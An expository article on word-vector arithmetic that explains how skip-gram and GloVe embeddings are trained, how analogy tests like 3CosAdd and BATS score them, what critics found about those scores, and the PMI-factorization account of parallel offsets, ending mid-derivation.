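# What word-vector arithmetic reveals about what a model has learned

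## Word vectors and the claims made from their geometry

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer model of language. The list typically has between 50 and 300 entries, which a training procedure sets from text alone. A list of 300 numbers is also a point in a 300-dimensional space, and words that people use in similar ways end up near one another. In many embeddings, pairs of words that are related in the same way are also separated by similar steps. For example, the step from *man* to *woman* is close to the step from *king* to *queen*, so *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*.

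Some researchers take this arithmetic to show that ordinary text carries traces of gender or geography. Others go much further and treat such steps as the parts from which a language model builds its answers. Judging between these views first requires knowing how the vectors are made.

### How training places the words

The best-known training method is skip-gram, which Google researchers released in 2013 as part of the word2vec software. It goes through a text word by word and uses the words around each one, called its context window. In "the queen wore a crown", a window of two words on either side of *queen* includes *the*, *wore* and *a*. A window of three also includes *crown*. Two words co-occur when one falls inside the other's window, and their co-occurrence count is the number of times this happens in the training text.

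Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbor, and adjusts them until a word's vector predicts its neighbors. The score of a pair of words is the dot product of their vectors, computed by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A function σ converts this score to a probability between 0 and 1. In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) give a reason for using two vectors per word. The word *dog* hardly ever appears next to itself, so that pair should score low, but the dot product of a vector with itself cannot be negative.

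The obvious way to train such a model compares each true neighbor with every word in the vocabulary, which can mean millions of terms at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with negative sampling. For each word *w* and true neighbor *c*, the program draws *k* random words *n* and adjusts the vectors to raise

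$$\log \sigma(v_w \cdot u_c) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v_w \cdot u_{n_i})$$

where *v* is a central-word vector and *u* a neighbor vector. The first term rewards a high score for the pair that occurred, and the sum rewards low scores for the random pairs. Between 5 and 20 random words suit a small training text, and 2 to 5 can be enough for a large one. Without them the task has a useless solution. As Goldberg and Levy point out, the program could give every word the same long vector, and every pair would then get a probability of practically 1.

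Some of the geometry comes from engineering choices. Word2vec discards most occurrences of very frequent words before it forms the windows. At the usual setting, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. Each window then covers more of the sentence, and Goldberg and Levy suggest that this makes the similarities between words more topical.

The Stanford NLP Group's GloVe method first makes one pass through the text to count how often words occur near each other. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. Rare co-occurrences get less weight because their counts are noisy.

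### Measures and terms

Raw co-occurrence counts are a poor guide to meaning, because *the* co-occurs with nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose that, given how often two words each occur in a text, chance alone would put them together 10 times, but they appear together 80 times. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 8, about 2.1. It would be zero if they appeared together exactly 10 times, and negative if they did so less often. Later derivations connect the dot products of trained vectors to PMI.

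Researchers mostly compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96. The training formula does not determine the cosines between words. Doubling every central-word vector along some axis and halving every neighbor vector along the same axis leaves all the dot products in the formula unchanged. This rescaling changes the cosines between words but keeps parallel steps parallel.

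An offset is the difference between two words' vectors. In a made-up embedding with two numbers per word, let *man* be (1, 1), *woman* (1, 3), *king* (4, 1) and *queen* (4, 3). The offset queen minus king is (0, 2), the same as woman minus man. Both offsets run along the vertical axis, so gender varies along that axis. A line along which a property varies is called a direction. Any other word's position along the gender direction gives it a gender score. Offsets in real embeddings never match exactly, so an analogy test adds one pair's offset to a third word's vector and checks whether the nearest word is the expected fourth.

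Word embeddings of this kind are static, so *bank* has the same vector whether the sentence concerns a river or a loan. A large language model also begins with one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word), but each of its layers computes a new vector that takes the surrounding text into account. These new vectors are called hidden states, and *bank* has different ones in "river bank" and "bank loan". To find out what a hidden state encodes, researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a property from the vector. For example, they might train it on hidden states from sentences labeled by whether the subject is singular or plural, then test it on new sentences. A linear probe multiplies each entry in the vector by a fixed weight, adds the results and predicts "plural" if the total passes a threshold.

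### From human analogies to word2vec

Psychologists proposed the arithmetic forty years before word2vec, as a theory of human thinking. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) treated concepts as points in a space and held that the best answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at C + B − A, the fourth corner of a parallelogram. They took their space from an earlier study in which people had rated how different the animals were in each pair of 30 mammals. Three dimensions reproduced those ratings reasonably well. Thirty-five students then ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", with the answers at graded distances from the predicted point. The nearest animal received 70.9% of first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This is good support for the parallelogram within one tidy category.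 But because the space came from human judgments of similarity, the result doesn't show whether a similar space could be derived from text.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network that learned its own vectors for people. The data were 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are, about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Each person entered the network as a single active unit, so the input made no two people more alike than any others. Six internal units had to carry all the information about that person. After training on 100 of the facts, one of these units separated English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family, although the input had no labels for any of these. The network got all four of the remaining facts right in one run and three in another.

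English people and their Italian counterparts had nearly the same internal pattern apart from the nationality unit, so the difference between them was already close to a shared offset. None of the six units encoded a person's sex. Hinton's likely explanation is that the relationship terms made it redundant, since *aunt* implies that the answer is a woman. So even in this small case, the vectors encoded what was useful for the task and could omit a property obvious to any human reader.

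In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported the king and queen regularity in vectors from a recurrent network, a language model that reads text one word at a time and predicts the next. Skip-gram vectors showed it too. Mikolov and colleagues found that Madrid minus Spain plus France lies closer to Paris than to any other word, though the model had been given no information about what a capital city is.

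The finding surprised people because the training objective doesn't require it. The formula above scores one word against one neighbor at a time and never compares one pair of words with another pair. Mikolov and colleagues argued that skip-gram's simplicity, a dot product and little more, doesn't by itself explain the straight lines, because recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also got better at analogies as their training text grew. Goldberg and Levy derived the whole objective, then asked why it produces good word vectors and answered, "Good question. We don't really know." A year later Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, still called it a mystery that such different methods produce similar linear structure.

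### Presence, arrangement and use

People who cite word-vector arithmetic may mean that the vectors contain certain information, that this information lies along a shared direction, or that the model uses it.

Information is present in a word's vector if some procedure can recover it from the vector. This claim is interesting only when the procedure works on words that weren't used to build it. Without that condition it would mean almost nothing, because every word has its own vector, so a lookup table could return the gender, spelling or price of anything in the vocabulary.

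A shared direction is a stronger claim, and it has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the weaker version, a flat boundary separates masculine from feminine words. In the stronger version, the offsets between them are also parallel. The weaker version can hold without the stronger, as it would if the toy embedding instead had *man* at (0, 0), *woman* at (1, 2), *king* at (0, 2) and *queen* at (1, 0). A linear probe can sort these words perfectly using only the first coordinate. But the two offsets, (1, 2) and (1, −2), have a cosine of −0.6, and the analogy fails because king minus man plus woman is (1, 4), which is closer to *woman* than to *queen*.

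A model uses information when its output depends on that information. There is little to find out about this in skip-gram, because the model only takes dot products with a word's vector. Adding the gender offset to *king* shifts its score with each possible neighbor by a fixed amount. In a large language model, many layers may lie between a hidden state and the output, so the output may not depend on information that a probe can easily extract from that state.

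Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) build *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* around this last gap. The hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. The survey counts 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. It separates the *formation* of a representation, where a feature becomes linearly readable from the vectors, from its *use*, where later computation draws on it to produce the output. Probes provide evidence of formation, but evidence of use requires an intervention, in which the researcher alters the representation and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

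Their complaint about the literature is that most of it relies on a version nobody could refute. If the hypothesis says that *all* features are directions, counterexamples exist already, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. If it says only that *some* are, then whenever a feature fails the test, a defender can reply that it was not one of the some. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name one model, one location inside it (usually a layer), one feature and one dataset. Formation then has a definite test. The feature is linearly represented if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* for which

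$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here emb(*x*) is the vector for input *x* at the chosen location, *y*(*x*) is the true value of the feature, and ℓ measures the error of the prediction. The error is averaged over the dataset *D*, and ε is the largest acceptable average. If ℓ counts wrong answers, an ε of 0.05 requires at least 95% accuracy. The model uses the feature if a specified change to that vector also causes the matching change in output, for example if changing the gender in a hidden state for *king* leads the model to continue with *she*.

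Each of the four specifications can decide the outcome. Linear probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when the feature was whether a piece was black or white. Accuracy at one of the middle layers rose to 99% when researchers redefined the feature as "mine or yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The choice of dataset matters as much for static embeddings, since GloVe vectors scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

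The definition is too easy to meet if ε is too large. If nine in ten words in the dataset are singular, setting *W* to zero and always answering "singular" gives an error of 0.1, so an ε of 0.1 would allow a claim of linear representation that makes no use of the vectors. A sensible ε has to be well below the error of such a guess. Formation in this sense is a weaker condition than parallel offsets, as the toy example shows, and a stronger one than presence, because information may be there in a form that only a non-linear probe recovers. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

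Each kind of evidence, from derivations and altered training texts to interventions inside language models, should be tested against the claims of presence, arrangement and use. The oldest and still most quoted kind is the score on an analogy test.

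## Analogy tests and what their scores measure

Each question in an analogy test has the form "A is to B as C is to what?" and one expected answer, D. With *man*, *woman* and *king* as A, B and C, D is *queen*. A program answers in four steps:

1. Scale every word's vector to length 1.
2. Compute the point B − A + C.
3. Strike A, B and C off the list of possible answers.
4. Return the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that point.

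An answer counts only if it is exactly D, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named the vector-arithmetic method 3CosAdd and ran it on a vocabulary of 189,533 words. A random guess would be right about once in 190,000 questions, so a score of 60% is far above chance. It doesn't prove that related pairs share an offset, though, because the program can also find D in other ways. Much of the later research on analogy tests tries to establish how often that happens.

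### The arithmetic as a sum of similarities

Because every word's vector has length 1, the score of any candidate word *x* is

$$\cos(x,\,B-A+C)=\frac{\cos(x,B)-\cos(x,A)+\cos(x,C)}{\lVert B-A+C\rVert}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one scores highest. Levy and Goldberg point out that the arithmetic is therefore equivalent to searching for a word that is similar to *woman* and *king* and dissimilar to *man*. This fully describes the search without mentioning a gender direction.

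In a sum, one large similarity can outweigh the others. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the program answered *Mosul*, an Iraqi city, instead of *Iraq*. These are the similarities behind the mistake, in one of the two kinds of vectors that Levy and Goldberg compared:

| Candidate | Similarity to England | Similarity to London | Similarity to Baghdad | Added and subtracted | Multiplied and divided |
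|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Iraq is more like England than Mosul is, because both are countries, but the difference is only 0.018. Mosul's advantage on Baghdad is 0.038, and that decides the sum. Levy and Goldberg's remedy, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides the similarities instead:

$$\frac{\cos(x,B)\,\cos(x,C)}{\cos(x,A)+0.001}$$

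The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The score now depends on proportional differences. Iraq's similarity to England is 58% higher than Mosul's, while Mosul's combined advantage on Baghdad and London is about 44%, so Iraq scores higher.

Levy and Goldberg tested word vectors computed directly from co-occurrence counts, without training. Each entry is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a particular neighbor in a particular position, such as *majesty* immediately before it, with negative values set to zero. They compared these vectors with skip-gram vectors trained on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, using the standard set of questions that Google researchers released with word2vec. Under addition, the skip-gram vectors scored 62.7% and the count-based vectors 45.1%. Under multiplication, the count-based vectors scored 68.2% and the skip-gram vectors 66.7%, so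 anything we infer from a high score about a trained embedding also applies to a table of word counts. Levy and Goldberg conclude that training preserves patterns already in the co-occurrence counts rather than discovering new ones.

They also tested the direction of the offset by itself. This version looks for the word *x* that maximizes

$$\cos(x-C,\;B-A)$$

so that the step from *king* to the answer points the same way as the step from *man* to *woman*, however long it is. If a relation were nothing more than a direction, this ought to work at least as well. The skip-gram score fell from 62.7% to 14.5%, and the count-based score from 45.1% to 0.75%. Levy and Goldberg's explanation is that many words lie in a feminine direction from *king*, and most of them aren't royal.

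Direction did better on questions from a 2012 research competition, scoring 44.8% against 38.5% for 3CosAdd. In those questions, the program only has to rank word pairs that people have already picked out as related. So the direction of an offset carries information about the relation, but a program searching the whole vocabulary depends on nearness to find the right word. The mistakes on verbs fit this account. Answers with the right verb in the wrong form (such as *walked* for *walking*) were more than ten times as common as answers with the wrong verb in the right form.

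### Easy relations and hard ones

The Google set has 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Nine of them are grammatical, such as plurals (*banana*, *bananas*) and comparatives (*bad*, *worse*). The other five cover capitals (in two categories), American cities and their states, currencies, and male and female words such as *boy* and *girl*. Its makers wrote 20 to 70 word pairs for each category and combined them in every possible way.

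An overall score on this set is a poor guide to how well a model does on any one relation, because the categories differ so much in size and difficulty. The two categories about capitals have 5,030 questions, ten times as many as the category of male and female words. They make up a quarter of the whole set and 57% of its non-grammatical part. With 3CosMul, Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram vectors scored 90.5% on the capitals of well-known countries, 86.1% on comparatives and 76.5% on male and female words, but 24.3% on turning adjectives into adverbs and 14.6% on currencies.

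Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set or BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four groups of ten:

- inflections, which change a word's grammatical form (*student*, *students*)
- derivations, which make a new word from an old one (*able*, *unable*; *argue*, *argument*)
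- lexicographic relations, the kind a thesaurus records (*sofa*, *couch*; *clean*, *dirty*)
- encyclopedic relations, which are facts about the world (*Athens*, *Greece*; *dog*, *bark*)

For the grammatical relations, Gladkova and colleagues left out words that a dictionary lists under more than one part of speech. *Walks*, for example, can be a verb or a plural noun, so its vector mixes the two. If a BATS question has several acceptable answers, any of them counts as correct.

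GloVe vectors scored much lower on BATS than on the Google set. Lee and colleagues cite a fall from 75% to under 30%, but those results come from different GloVe vectors. Gladkova and colleagues trained one set of GloVe vectors, tested it on both collections, and found a larger drop, from 80.4% to 28.5%. Only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20%. Scores were high and low on the same relations when they tested vectors made by compressing a PMI table to 1,000 dimensions. With a window of three words, those vectors scored 77% on capitals, 71% on regular plurals, 33% on opposites such as *up* and *down*, 25% on male and female words, and zero on matching animals to their shelters.

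Different settings might have improved the scores for some of these relations. Gladkova and colleagues found that half of the 40 relations kept improving as the vectors grew, up to or near the largest size, while most of the others peaked at smaller sizes. No window size suited every relation, and no setting they tried made the arithmetic work for all of them. The claim that embeddings encode relations as offsets therefore has to be made separately for each relation, and for many relations an ordinary analogy test doesn't support it.

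### Right answers without the offset

High scores may not come from the vector offset. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested three skip-gram embeddings that differed only in their context window on the Google questions, which have the form "A is to B as C is to what?" When Linzen didn't exclude the input words from the possible answers, the nearest word to the computed point was C in 93% of cases and B in another 5%. Without that exclusion, king minus man plus woman typically gives *king*. Linzen grants that a sensible person would also rule out the input words. But excluding them in the program supplies part of the answer, so a correct result is weaker evidence about the geometry.

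Linzen also scored programs that misuse the offset or do without it. One returns the nearest neighbor of C without using A or B, and it got 70% of the plurals right. Another subtracts the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the answer, but it still got 45% of the plurals right. An analogy program can find *bananas* from *banana* because the two words are neighbors, with little or no help from *apple* and *apples*.

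Plurals are the extreme case. Across the whole set, with a window of five words on each side, the arithmetic scored 60%, which was 36 percentage points better than returning C's nearest neighbor. A two-word window lowered the overall score to 53% but increased the lead over the nearest-neighbor program to 42 points. Someone who chose between these embeddings by overall score, as is usual, would reject the one with the best evidence of shared offsets.

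Another check is to reverse the questions. If Chicago is to Illinois as Sacramento is to California, then Illinois is to Chicago as California is to Sacramento. The offset only changes sign, so accuracy should stay the same, but on American cities and states it fell from 69% to 17%.

Linzen's explanation is that many cities belong to one state, and a relation like that can't have one exact offset. Suppose a single offset *o* took both Chicago and Springfield to Illinois:

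$$\text{Chicago}+o=\text{Illinois}=\text{Springfield}+o$$

If adding the same offset *o* to any city's vector gave its state's vector, then Chicago + *o* = Illinois = Springfield + *o*. Chicago and Springfield would then have the same vector, as would every other city in Illinois. Offsets of different lengths could still be parallel, but only if all the cities lay on one straight line through their state. BATS contains many of these many-to-one relations, including animals and their class, countries and their language, and things and their color.

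Unequal offsets can't be the whole explanation, because they put the computed point off target by the same distance in both directions and so should lower accuracy equally in both. But the program has only a few dozen states to choose from when going from city to state, while going back it has to pick Sacramento from among many Californian cities. Accuracy on the capitals of well-known countries also fell on reversal, from 90% to 53%, even though each of those countries has one capital. Across all 14 categories, the effect of reversal on the arithmetic correlated at 0.72 with its effect on the nearest-neighbor program. So the score depends heavily on how many other words lie near the answer.

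Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested GloVe vectors on BATS and found that accuracy also fell as C and D got farther apart. They use this to explain why accuracy was 59% on inflections but only 8% on derivations. *Man* and *woman* both appear near words like *sit*, *sleep* and *drink*, so their vectors are close, while *happy* and *happiness* appear in different grammatical contexts and end up farther apart.

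The exclusion rule, which bars the program from answering with a word in the question, also makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. The answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is *white*, which the rule excludes. The rule also prevents the program from answering *doctor* to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", which matters when people cite such analogies as evidence of bias.

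Excluding the input words from the possible answers can reverse the ranking of two sets of vectors. Schluter (2018) found this with published GloVe vectors in *The word analogy testing caveat*. With the input words excluded, as is usual, the Google score rises from 46.2% with 50 dimensions to 71.9% with 300. With them allowed, it falls from 30.4% to 19.4%. Nearly all the input words returned in that case were C, the third word in the analogy.

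Some relations' scores fall less than those of plurals under this kind of check. In *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017) pooled four test sets into 147 categories and about 152,000 questions. They scored each answer as one divided by D's rank in the program's ordering of the vocabulary, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. To isolate the gain from the arithmetic, they then subtracted the score D would have received in a plain list of the nearest neighbors of B or of C, whichever ranked it higher.

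In the Google set, the arithmetic raised the average score for plurals only from 0.71 to 0.84, but it raised the average for capitals of well-known countries from 0.20 to 0.95. Names of people and places gained 0.42 on average, inflections 0.35 and derivations 0.11. The 95 categories of ordinary word meaning gained nothing on average. The only clear exception among them was gender, which rose from 0.62 to 0.93 in the Google set. Finley and colleagues remark that the widely quoted example of word-vector arithmetic comes from this exception.

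Finley and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic works when only a small set of words tends to appear near one member of a pair and not the other. *He* and *his* appear near *king*, *she* and *her* near *queen*, and the same few pronouns separate *actor* from *actress*. No similarly small set of words separates a thing from its parts. They did not test this interpretation by changing the text, but it fits the inflections. For example, *hot* and *hotter* differ mainly in how they occur with a few grammatical words such as *than*.

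### Taking the score apart

How much of a score comes from parallel offsets? Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, answered this with algebra. Let *o*₁ be the offset B − A, from *man* to *woman*, and *o*₂ the offset D − C, from *king* to *queen*. Since D equals C + *o*₂, the dot product that decides the ranking splits into three terms:

$$(C+o_1)\cdot D \;=\; C\cdot D \;+\; o_1\cdot o_2 \;+\; o_1\cdot C$$

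The term C·D measures how similar *king* and *queen* are, and *o*₁·*o*₂ measures how well the two offsets agree. The last term, *o*₁·C, doesn't involve D, so it's the same for every candidate. In the toy embedding from the previous section, *king* is (4, 1), *queen* is (4, 3) and both offsets are (0, 2), so the terms are 19, 4 and 2. Even though the offsets match exactly, 19 of the 25 points come from the similarity between *king* and *queen*.

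Fournier and colleagues computed the average of each term for every BATS relation, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The similarity between C and D was the largest term. Agreement between the offsets was always positive, which is some evidence for shared directions, but it was almost always smaller than the similarity between C and D.

The same algebra explains why the program returns *king* whenever it's allowed to. For vectors of length 1, D comes out ahead of C only if

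$$o_1\cdot o_2 \;>\; 1-\cos(C,D)$$

The offsets must be similar enough to make up for the distance between *king* and *queen*. If the two offsets are equally long, the distance cancels out and the condition is just that the cosine between the offsets is greater than 0.5. In the Google News vectors, the average cosine was about 0.3 for inflections and 0.2 or less for each of the other three groups.

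Schluter, like Rogers and colleagues, had suggested a different reason why *king* remains the nearest word: *man* and *woman* are so close together that adding their offset hardly moves *king*. Fournier and colleagues reply that even a short step would usually be enough to reach *queen*, since related pairs have offsets of similar length. In fact, the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding one to *king* leads far away to a region with no words, so *king* is still the nearest.

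### Related pairs and shuffled pairs

An average cosine of 0.3 between offsets is too low for the arithmetic to work without excluding the input words from the candidate answers, but it could still reflect a real regularity. We first have to rule out a simpler explanation. Countries occupy one region of an embedding and capitals another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction, even if the capital belongs to a different country.

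The offsets from countries to their capitals can be nearly parallel even when the vectors don't encode which capital belongs to which country. Suppose a two-dimensional space has *France* at (1, 1), *China* at (1, 2), *Paris* at (11, 2) and *Beijing* at (11, 1). The offset from France to Paris is (10, 1) and the one from China to Beijing is (10, −1), which gives a cosine of 0.98. The offsets for the wrong pairs, France to Beijing and China to Paris, are both (10, 0), which gives a cosine of 1. Both cosines are high because the space separates capitals from countries.

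Schluter argues that an embedding can place similar words close together without supporting analogies. Suppose *Dane*, *Frenchman* and *Spaniard* form one group and *Danish*, *French* and *Spanish* another. Shuffling the vectors within the first group leaves the average similarity among the nationalities unchanged, because the same vectors are still there, but each nationality is no longer paired with its language. The argument shows that analogies can't be inferred merely from similar words lying close together. It does not show that training would produce the shuffled arrangement, since training fits each word to its own neighbors in the text, and *Dane* and *Frenchman* have different neighbors.

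The problem also affects the familiar pictures in which parallel lines run from countries to their capitals. Researchers usually draw these pictures by projecting the vectors onto their first two principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. If the words form two groups, the greatest variation is likely to be between the groups, so the lines all point the same way. Schluter notes that almost any two well-separated groups will produce this effect.

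Fournier and colleagues separate the two possibilities with two measures. Their offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of all *N* word pairs in a relation:

$$\mathrm{OCS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(o_i,o_j)$$

A cosine of 1 means that two offsets are perfectly parallel. The pairing consistency score measures whether the offsets of the right pairs are more parallel than those of wrong pairs. Shuffling the second words among the pairs creates the wrong pairs, so France might go with Ottawa and Canada with Beijing. The score is the chance that a randomly drawn cosine between true offsets is higher than a randomly drawn cosine between shuffled ones (the AUC), averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that the offsets of the right pairs are no more parallel than those of the wrong pairs.

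These are the results for the Google News vectors, averaged over the ten relations in each group:

| Relations | Analogy score | Analogy score, input words allowed | Offset concentration, true pairs | Offset concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
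| Lexicographic | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections show a clear regularity. A randomly chosen cosine between true offsets is higher than one between shuffled offsets 85% of the time. Derivations also show a clear regularity, even though their analogy score is lower than that of encyclopedic facts. Encyclopedic offsets are more concentrated than derivational ones, but most of that concentration remains after shuffling, so it comes mainly from the separation between the groups. The encyclopedic analogy score is also the only one that doesn't fall when the program is allowed to return input words, probably because several of these relations have questions, like the one about snow and sugar, where an input word is the right answer.

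Concentration can even be higher for unrelated pairs than for related ones. Fournier and colleagues made unrelated pairs by joining the starting words of one BATS relation to the end words of another, for example singular nouns to past-tense verbs. In three of the four groups, some of these meaningless sets had offsets that were more parallel on average than those of the real relations. Concentration fell to zero only when they drew both words at random from the vocabulary. Pairing consistency stayed at 0.5 for all of the made-up sets, as it should.

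The encyclopedic result and that of Finley and colleagues, who found some of their largest gains on capitals, can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because the encyclopedic group also includes the sounds and shelters of animals. Adding *Paris* minus *France* to *China* moves the point from the region of countries to the region of capitals, and the difference between almost any capital and any country would do much the same. *Beijing* is then the closest match because it is the capital most like *China*. So the offset helps by supplying the category, but the pairing comes from the similarity between the two words. A nearest-neighbor baseline can't detect the offset's contribution, because it never leaves the region where it starts.

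Fournier and colleagues agree with the critics that the standard test is defective, and they recommend abandoning it. But they reject the conclusion, implied by some critics, that the original discovery was an illusion. All six embeddings they examined had pairing consistency above chance in all four groups. GloVe, for example, scored 0.860 for inflections and 0.710 for derivations. The evidence for regular pairing is very weak for lexicographic relations, where no embedding scored above 0.552.

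The choice of measure also changes which embedding looks best. Numberbatch, which combines text-based vectors with a database of general knowledge, scored below word2vec on ordinary analogies in every group (36.0% against 68.6% on inflections). But it had the highest pairing consistency in every group, at 0.924 for inflections. Leaderboards based on analogy scores may therefore have ranked embeddings by the wrong property for years.

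A pairing consistency of 0.851 means that the right pairs are reliably more parallel than the wrong ones, but they are still far from forming the parallelogram in the usual diagram. Their average cosine is 0.295, an angle of about 73 degrees. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes the parallelism as weak, with offsets nearer to perpendicular than to parallel. A consistent departure from perpendicular of that size is still worth explaining, because two random directions in 300 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

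### What a correct answer licenses

If the program answers *queen*, then *queen* had the highest total of similarities among all the words except *king*, *man* and *woman*, which are excluded. Since nobody gave the training program a list of royal titles, the co-occurrence statistics must contain enough information to single out *queen*. This is the claim of presence, and a high score over many questions supports it. But the information may be only that two words are alike, as it mostly is for *banana* and *bananas*.

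To claim a shared direction, a researcher needs evidence that the offset improves on a nearest-neighbor baseline and that correct pairs have more parallel offsets than shuffled ones. Inflections have both. For capitals, there is strong evidence that the offset improves on the baseline, but it may contribute only the category. The gender offset also clearly beats the baseline, though a few pronouns may account for much of the effect. Lee and colleagues' requirement that each claim be about one feature is especially important here, because a total score on the Google set mixes 14 relations in arbitrary proportions.

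A wrong answer is even weaker evidence about what the embedding contains. D may have many close neighbors, the question may have several good answers, or the test's rules may exclude the right one. The vectors may also encode the relation in a form that subtraction can't recover. Rogers and colleagues cite experiments in which a program trained on labeled examples used the same vectors to recover relations that 3CosAdd had missed. A low score therefore shows that the arithmetic didn't produce the expected answers, but only sometimes that the embedding lacks the relation.

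Researchers can't tell from either outcome whether a model uses the offset, because the testing program subtracts *man* and adds *woman*. This is also true when the vectors come from a large language model.

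## Why co-occurrence counts produce parallel offsets

The usual explanation for partly parallel offsets is that the vectors are a compressed copy of a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) whose rows already form rough parallelograms. A little calculus is enough to derive the link between training and this table. It is harder to explain why ordinary text produces such a table, and why the parallelograms remain when training reduces thousands of columns to a few hundred.

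### The table behind the vectors

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) worked out which dot products the skip-gram formula favors. Take all the terms of the formula, over the whole training text, that involve one word *w* and one neighbor *c*. Let *x* be the dot product of their vectors, #(*w*,*c*) their co-occurrence count, #(*w*) and #(*c*) their separate totals, *N* the number of word-neighbor pairs in the text, and *k* the number of random words drawn for each true neighbor. The terms add up to

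$$\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)\;+\;k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{N}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

The fraction multiplied by *k* is how often *c* should turn up among the random words drawn for *w*. Raising *x* helps on the true pairs and hurts on the random ones, and the sum is greatest where the two effects balance:

$$e^{x}=\frac{\#(w,c)\,N}{k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad v_w\cdot u_c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

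Suppose again that two words appear together 80 times where chance would give 10. With five random words drawn per true neighbor, the pair also comes up about 50 times by random draw. The best dot product is then log(80/50), or 0.47, which is log 8 minus log 5. The function σ turns 0.47 into 0.62, the share of true pairs among the 130 occurrences.

Skip-gram therefore approximates one huge table, with a row for every word and a column for every neighbor, as the product of two thin ones, which is called matrix factorization. The derivation assumes that every dot product can reach its best value independently of the others, which would require vectors with an extremely large number of dimensions. With a vocabulary of 189,533 words, the table has about 36 billion entries, while two sets of 300-number vectors contain only about 114 million numbers. Some entries also can't be matched at all, because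 two words that never appear together have a PMI of minus infinity.

Levy and Goldberg found that, with five random words per neighbor, skip-gram vectors missed the best possible value of the training formula by 39.3% at 100 dimensions and by 7.1% at 1,000. The errors fall mostly on rare pairs, since a frequent pair contributes more terms to the formula and a mistake on it moves the total further from the best value.

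### When the rows form a parallelogram

The Stanford researchers who made GloVe proposed a condition on the text that would explain the analogies. For every possible neighbor *c*,

$$\frac{p(c\mid \text{king})}{p(c\mid \text{queen})}=\frac{p(c\mid \text{man})}{p(c\mid \text{woman})}$$

where *p*(*c*|king) is the probability of finding *c* near *king*. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, give examples. Both ratios should be close to 1 for neutral words such as *food*, above 1 for *he* or *Henry*, and below 1 for *she*, *dress* or *Elizabeth*. The condition is strict, because the two ratios have to match and not merely lie on the same side of 1. If *he* is eight times as common near *king* as near *queen*, it must also be eight times as common near *man* as near *woman*.

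The logarithm of *p*(*c*|*w*) is PMI(*w*,*c*) plus log *p*(*c*), and the second part is the same for all four words. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},c)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},c)=\mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},c)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{woman},c)$$

This holds in every column, so king's row minus man's row plus woman's row is exactly queen's row. Subtracting log *k* from every entry preserves this equality because the log *k* terms cancel.

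One more step leads from the rows to the vectors. If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, then for every neighbor *c*

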